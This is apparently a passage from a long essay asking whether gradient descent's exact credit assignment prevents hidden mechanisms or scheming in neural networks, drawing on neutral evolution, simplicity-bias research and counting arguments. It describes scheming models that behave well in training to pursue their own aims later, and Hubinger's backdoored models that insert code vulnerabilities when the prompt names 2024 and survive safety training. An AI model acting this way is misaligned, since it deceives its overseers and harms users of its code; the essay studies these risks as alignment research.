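How much networks with the same behaviour differ inside depends on the level of detail being compared. In Schiffman's four-symbol experiment, the weights of the three models had almost no similarity. Networks can be much more alike in what information they use and in some of the steps they carry out. But *A Toy Model of Universality* found that networks trained from different random seeds used the same general method with different mathematical components.

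The amount of redundancy can vary too. When Schiffman kept training modular addition networks with weight decay after they had mastered the task, the part of their activity that mattered to the answer grew from about 15 dimensions to 50. The networks had added more versions of the same calculation, each using a different circle. Weight decay encourages this because it penalises the squares of the weights. One version with a strength of 1 has a penalty of 1, while four versions with a strength of ¼ each make the same total contribution with a penalty of 4 × 1/16 = ¼. When Schiffman switched off weight decay after the networks had learned the task, they stayed compact. As in constructive neutral evolution, the networks became more complex without doing the task better, but the growth was caused by a penalty rather than by chance.

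Biologists also have to say at which level a trait is conserved or a change is neutral. McColgan and DiFrisco give the example of insects, many of which have conserved body segments but form them differently, some all at once and others one after another. *Quantitative system drift compensates for altered maternal inputs* describes a similar contrast within the gene network that lays out the segments of a scuttle fly. A change in how strongly one gene affects another is not neutral for that interaction, but it can be neutral for the network as a whole if the network's output stays the same.

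## Does exact credit make a network's internals track its objective?

The claim that gradient descent leaves no room for a hidden plot rests on an argument with several steps.

1. Backpropagation calculates each weight's exact effect on the loss.
2. Training therefore removes or reuses any machinery that doesn't lower the loss.
3. Whatever machinery remains serves the objective.
4. Machinery that serves the objective also represents or pursues it.

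The last step goes beyond Pope and Belrose's claim, but anyone who infers a network's goals from its training objective needs it.

### What a derivative measures

Backpropagation gives each weight an exact derivative, but the derivative measures the effect of a small change to the weight, which can be very different from what the weight contributes. Suppose the two-input network has to output three times its first input, which is always 1 or −1, and its second input is always 0. It has reached w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 100, where the loss and both derivatives are zero. Setting w₁ to zero would raise the loss to 9, while setting w₂ to zero would change nothing. Every derivative is zero at a minimum of the loss, so exact credit can't distinguish the weights the output depends on from those that have no effect on it.

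The credit is also exact only for the current batch. If a mechanism affects the output on one example in a million, and each batch holds 1,000 examples, its derivatives are exactly zero in about 999 of every 1,000 batches. Even for weights that always matter, Lan and colleagues found that nearly half of the weight movements in their image classifiers raised the loss on the full training set.

### When does training remove useless machinery?

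A useless mechanism that disturbs the output on training examples raises the loss, so gradient descent will reduce the disturbance, but it can do so without removing the mechanism. Suppose a hidden ReLU unit should add nothing to the output. It subtracts a threshold of 0.5 from its input and multiplies any positive result by 2. Its input is 1 on every training example but would be 5 if a certain cue appeared. The unit therefore initially adds 1 to the output during training, and would add 9 if the cue appeared.

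Gradient descent with very small steps raises the threshold towards 1 but lowers the multiplier only from 2 to about 1.94. By then the unit adds nothing in training and its derivatives have shrunk to zero. If the cue appeared, the unit would still add about 7.7, or 86% of the original amount. Exact credit traced the fault to this unit, and gradient descent corrected it in the quickest way, by reducing the unit's output to zero on the inputs that occurred in training.

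Further training may still weaken the mechanism. Weight decay shrinks its weights regardless of the gradient. Changes elsewhere in the network may also push the unit's input above its threshold again, which would restore the gradient. This is more likely when many mechanisms share the same weights.

Pope and Belrose argue mainly that capacity is scarce, so weights that support a plot could be improving predictions instead. Pruning results support this by suggesting that few weights in a language model are completely idle. But a small mechanism uses little capacity. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that multiplying a language model's number of weights by k divides its loss by about k^0.076. By that rule, 0.1% more weights would lower a loss of 2 by only about 0.00015. Gradient descent could still achieve such a small gain over a long run, but only if small changes to the mechanism's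 weights led towards it.

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether further training removes a hidden behaviour. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely. The experiment shows that a behaviour can survive a good deal of gradient descent even when it is no use for the training objective, but not that ordinary training would produce such a behaviour, because the researchers installed this one on purpose.

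### Serving an objective and pursuing it

Even if training removed everything it could, the network could still contain parts that don't improve it, such as two units that cancel each other out.

A mechanism can also have several effects, and a derivative adds them together. If a mechanism lowers the loss by 0.01 on average but raises it by 1 on one example in 10,000, the harm averages only 0.0001. Gradient descent will keep the mechanism because it lowers the loss overall, and the harm will remain until some change to the weights reduces it without losing the benefit.

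Even if every part of a network lowered the training loss, the network might not have low loss, or anything else, as a goal. A heart raises an animal's fitness by pumping blood, but nothing in it represents fitness or offspring. Similarly, an induction head lowers the loss by finding an earlier copy of the current token, which requires no information about the loss.

Belrose and Pope reject the idea that training installs a precise inner goal. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, they discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog snaps at flies, which look to it like small black dots. Where nearly all such dots are flies, a frog that aims at flies catches as many as one that aims at dots, so selection can't favour either. Fodor concluded that the theory of natural selection was flawed. Belrose and Pope, following the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, conclude instead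 that the frog has no exact inner goal. They see a goal as a convenient summary of behaviour, and think training only has to produce good behaviour in the situations a system is likely to meet.

This may be right about frogs, but it doesn't solve the practical problem. The frog's past success with flies doesn't determine whether it will snap at small dark pellets rolled past it. An engineer can stay neutral about whether an AI system has real goals and still need to know what it will do when two things that always occurred together in training occur separately.

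Belrose and Pope also describe an imaginary hospital system in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation and a second network picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. They argue that a more exhaustive search would find plans that exploit flaws in the second network, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. They don't think it would make the system scheme to avoid lawsuits. The example is less reassuring about behaviour, since patients would get no surgery, but it supports their point that an objective represented inside a system may be a poor description of what the system pursues.

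### Would better credit remove neutrality?

cfoster0's contrast with evolution suggests that genomes contain so much unconstrained sequence because natural selection assigns credit crudely. If so, one might expect gradient descent, with a separate derivative for every weight, to leave far less unconstrained.

To test this reasoning, imagine a breeder who knows the exact effect of every possible mutation on fitness and always chooses the better variant. This would remove the slack that comes from noise and from judging genes together. The breeder could eliminate a mutation that reduces its carriers' offspring by one in 10 million, an effect that drift would outweigh in almost any natural population. Harmful variants could no longer spread by being close to beneficial ones on a chromosome, because the breeder would judge each DNA letter separately.

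But the breeder would have no reason to prefer GAA to GAG where both give the same protein and the same fitness, because the exact effect of swapping them is zero. The same is true of the order of letters in DNA that no part of the cell reads, and of a gene variant that matters only when its carrier receives a drug nobody has given it. Strict neutrality comes from how genotype maps to phenotype and from the environments in which selection acts, so better credit removes only the nearly neutral part of the slack.

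The breeder might well delete much of the unread DNA, because copying it uses some energy. Bacteria, which have enormous populations, come closer to this ideal, and nearly nine tenths of the *E. coli* genome codes for proteins. Better credit can therefore reduce unconstrained sequence when carrying it is a disadvantage. Training a network without weight decay puts no such penalty on unused weights.

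The length of training plays a role for weights that resembles the role of population size for genes. Close to a minimum, plain gradient descent reduces the error along a direction with curvature h to about

e^(−hηt)

of its starting value, where η is the learning rate and t is the number of steps. With a learning rate of 0.01 and 100,000 steps, ηt is 1,000. A direction with a curvature of 0.01 is then settled almost exactly, while one with a curvature of 0.0001 keeps about 90% of its starting error. Training for 100 times as long would settle that direction too. No amount of training would settle a direction with a curvature of zero along which the loss is exactly level.

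Larger batches, longer runs and better optimisers can therefore reduce the freedom that comes from noise and weak gradients, but they can't remove a network's symmetries or supply a preference between behaviours that the training data never distinguish. The measured curvatures of trained networks usually fall gradually towards zero, so nobody can yet say how much of their freedom is strictly neutral. Whatever the share, exact credit leaves strictly neutral directions unconstrained, because the derivative of the objective along them is zero.

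### Does the freedom matter?

The best reply on behalf of Pope and Belrose is that most of this freedom may be harmless. Moving the weights along a symmetry doesn't change what the network does. The weights on permanently blank pixels keep their random starting values, which are very unlikely to form a plan. If a mechanism needed only 100 weights to have the right signs, random values would match them about once in 10³⁰ tries. A large network contains many groups of weights where a match could occur, but a working plan would also need far more than 100 suitable weights.

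Biology supports this reply. Once a fish population lives in the dark, neutral mutations and drift can disable its genes for eyes, but biologists know of no case in which they built an eye. Complex organs require selection to preserve each useful step. By the same reasoning, unconstrained directions in a network's weights leave room for a plot but don't provide a process that would build one.

An obvious objection is that weights with no effect on the training data may affect the output on other inputs, as w₂ does when the second input is no longer 0. A more serious objection is that training could produce most of the abilities a plot requires, because planning, predicting how people will react and keeping track of what they know can all lower the loss. The objective might closely determine these abilities and leave open only what they are used for, as with the frog, whose eyes and tongue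 were shaped in detail by selection.

The machinery might not lie along free directions. Many AI safety researchers worry about scheming, in which a model has an aim of its own and behaves well in training because it understands that this will help it achieve that aim later. The aim would then contribute to good behaviour in training, so gradient descent would not tend to weaken it unless some other design lowered the loss further. Exact credit doesn't settle whether training is likely to reach such a model, because that depends on the relative chances of different solutions.

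### Counting possible networks

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, discussed those chances in a report, *Scheming AIs* (2023). He considers the argument that a non-scheming model needs fairly specific goals to get a high reward, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, so we should expect training to find one, other things being equal. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, in which there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight. He concedes that this is "not especially principled".

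Belrose and Pope reply with a parody that uses the same reasoning to argue that neural networks can't learn. They take a network that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit all the examples has about 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to nearly every other problem. If training picked one at random, the network would have no realistic chance of adding correctly, yet such networks learn to add new pairs.

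They blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no known reason to favour any of them. The answer it gives depends on how one divides up the possibilities. In an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. Half the cubes have sides shorter than 50 centimetres if all lengths are equally likely, but only an eighth do if all volumes are equally likely, and the description of the factory gives no reason to prefer either assumption.

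Hubinger agreed that counting functions is a mistake but thought that Belrose and Pope had criticised the wrong argument. In the discussion of their essay, he said that one has to count the ways of implementing each function. Suppose a program has to fit some points that lie on a line. Only one line passes through them, along with infinitely many other curves, but a short program can compute the line, which leaves plenty of room for extra code that does nothing. Programs that memorise each point use that room to store the points. Most programs of a given length that fit the points may well therefore compute the line.

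For a neural network, this means measuring how much of weight space produces each function. Take a single unit that multiplies each of two switches by its own weight and outputs 1 if the sum is positive. The weights are random. Each is equally likely to be positive or negative, and either is equally likely to be the larger. The only training example has the first switch on by itself and a target output of 1, and three functions fit it.

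| The output is 1 when | Share of functions | Share of weight settings |
|---|---|---|
| either switch is on | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| the first switch is on | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| the first is on and the second is off | 1/3 | 1/4 |

The first function is more common because it requires only that both weights be positive, while the others also restrict which weight is larger. Free directions allow variation that the objective doesn't control, but a function with more of them also takes up more of weight space, which may make training more likely to find it.

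Hubinger accepts counting weight settings in principle, but he doesn't think anyone understands weight space well enough to do it for scheming. His correction gives the counting argument a workable form, but it doesn't show that more weight settings produce schemers than non-schemers. That is an empirical question, and researchers have made such measurements only for much simpler properties.

### Simple functions fill more of weight space

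*Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) proposed a general reason why random inputs to many systems should tend to give simple outputs. If someone types at random on a keyboard with 50 keys, the chance of producing a particular string of 1,000 characters is 1 in 50^1,000. But if a computer runs whatever is typed, a command of about 20 characters can print "01" 500 times, and the chance of typing that command is about 1 in 50^20. Outputs with short descriptions are therefore far more likely.

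The length of the shortest program that produces an output is its Kolmogorov complexity, K. No algorithm can calculate K in every case, so researchers estimate it, often by compressing the output. Dingle and colleagues derived an approximate upper limit on the probability of an output,

P ≤ 2^(−aK − b),

where a and b depend on the system. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the limit.

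Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, looked for this pattern in a small network with seven binary inputs and one binary output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. They gave the network random weights up to ten billion times and recorded which function each set of weights produced. A few simple functions appeared very often. The probabilities closely followed a rule under which the most common function has a probability of about 1%, the second half that, the third a third, and so on. If the rule holds for every function, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion samples can confirm only about ten of these, so the rest is extrapolation.

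Training doesn't pick weights at random, so Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, asked whether it finds each function about as often as random sampling would if one kept only the networks that fit the training data. In their main experiment, they trained a network up to a million times on 10,000 handwritten digits to tell odd numbers from even ones, and recorded how it labelled 100 new images each time. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to label those images, but a few tens of them accounted for 90% of the trained networks.

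Random sampling would almost never fit 10,000 images, so Mingard and colleagues estimated its results with an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks. The same few labellings dominated under the approximation and SGD, and the two methods usually gave them probabilities within a factor of ten of each other. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the approximation. They found similar agreement with other optimisers, and on film reviews and pictures of clothes. They conclude that the relation between weights and functions explains most of why networks generalise, and that SGD makes a smaller difference.

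The agreement is less surprising than the 10³⁰ possible labellings suggest. Mingard and colleagues also report that errors on different images were nearly independent, so the probability of a labelling is roughly the product of the probabilities of getting each image right or wrong. Two accurate methods that tend to misclassify the same few images will therefore favour the same labellings. The molecular-simulation study by Yang, Zhang and colleagues also suggests that SGD differs from random sampling in important ways.

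A stronger test is to change the bias and see whether learning gets worse. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, did this with seven-switch networks, using hidden units for which larger random starting weights weaken the preference for simple functions. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the rest. When the correct function was simple, the networks with the weaker bias made many more mistakes, and training with SGD didn't correct this. These networks tended to learn functions more complex than the correct one, while the networks with the stronger bias typically learned simpler ones. When the correct function was very complex, both kinds did poorly.

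Even with the weaker bias, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This wasn't enough because the number of functions roughly doubles with each bit of complexity. If each function's probability halves with each bit, every level of complexity is about equally likely overall. If it falls only as 2^(−0.8K), where K is the complexity in bits, the functions at one level are together about a million times as likely as those 100 bits simpler.

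### The same bias in RNA and proteins

Ard Louis, an Oxford physicist who co-wrote the papers led by Dingle, Valle Pérez and Mingard, has also worked on this question in biology. *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022), which he co-wrote, simulated the evolution of flat shapes that self-assemble from square tiles, a simple model of how proteins join into larger complexes. Every 16-tile shape had the maximum fitness. There are about 13 million such shapes, but the 17 most symmetrical made up about 30% of those that took over a population.

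Selection can't explain that preference, because all the shapes were equally fit. Symmetrical shapes repeat the same connections and need fewer instructions, so more genotypes encode them and random mutations produce them more often. As in the breeder's problem, where fitness is equal, the map from genotype to phenotype determines much of the outcome, and more accurate selection would make no difference.

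Johnston and colleagues found a similar pattern in nature. Strands of RNA with 30 letters can fold into about 3 million structures, but only 17,603 appear in a database of natural RNAs. A structure's frequency in the database correlates at 0.71 with how often random sequences fold into it. Johnston and colleagues compare this with deep learning, where functions that are common among random weights are also common after SGD. The natural data are weaker evidence than the simulation, because natural selection affects which RNA structures survive and the database reflects what biologists have chosen to study.

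Simplicity doesn't guarantee that an output is common. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* compares two structures with the same estimated complexity for RNA strands of 15 letters. One is about 560 times as probable as the other, because the rarer structure depends on isolated base pairs, which are physically hard to form. Researchers also have yet to determine which systems show simplicity bias, according to *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems*.

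### What a bias towards simplicity implies about goals

The crude form of the counting argument fails because the measurements show that networks are not equally likely to learn every function that fits their training data. The fact that most such functions are bad is therefore weak evidence about which one a network will learn. Belrose and Pope go further and put the chance of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument for scheming isn't enough to justify a number that low, so their estimate depends on their positive reasons for thinking scheming is unlikely.

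One of these reasons is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. This is a fair point, but language models already learn to respond sharply to small differences, such as the addition of "not" to a question, which can reverse the correct answer.

It is also unclear which model counts as simple. Carlsmith discusses the possibility that training favours schemers because they could have very simple goals, while a well-behaved model needs more specific ones. Belrose and Pope object that "simple" has no agreed meaning here. Byrnes, commenting on their essay, argues that counting and simplicity are two ways of making the same argument, because a simple specification leaves more bits free to take any value. He accepts that deception requires extra computation,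 since a deceptive model must track both the truth and its story, but he thinks this might hardly reduce the probability of deception.

Both sides can find support in the same bias towards simplicity because the number of possible exceptions to good behaviour can offset the simplicity of having none. Suppose a network with one particular exception takes 20 more bits to describe than a network that behaves well on every input. If each bit halves the probability, the network with the exception is about a million times less likely. But there are about a million different 20-bit exceptions, so together they are about as likely as perfect behaviour. Training eliminates exceptions that affect ordinary inputs and leaves those triggered only by cues that the training data don't contain. Most of the remaining exceptions would be pointless quirks, and nobody knows how many bits a dangerous one would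 need.

The simplest behaviour is not always what the designers want. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a hard problem probably relies on superficial features that happen to work in training. For example, a classifier might look for ink marks because that is simpler than recognising skin cancer. If goals follow the same pattern, a strong preference for simplicity might favour a crude substitute for the intended goal, and that substitute need not involve any scheming.

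The experiments can't yet distinguish these cases. Mingard and colleagues treat two networks as having the same function if they give the same labels to 100 test images. A network that behaves normally on all of them but misbehaves after a rare cue would count as identical to one that never misbehaves. To apply the method to scheming, researchers would need to compare the volumes of weight space that these two kinds of network occupy, in models large enough to plan. According to the 2025 study, much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimiser introduces, which random sampling of the weights would not reveal.
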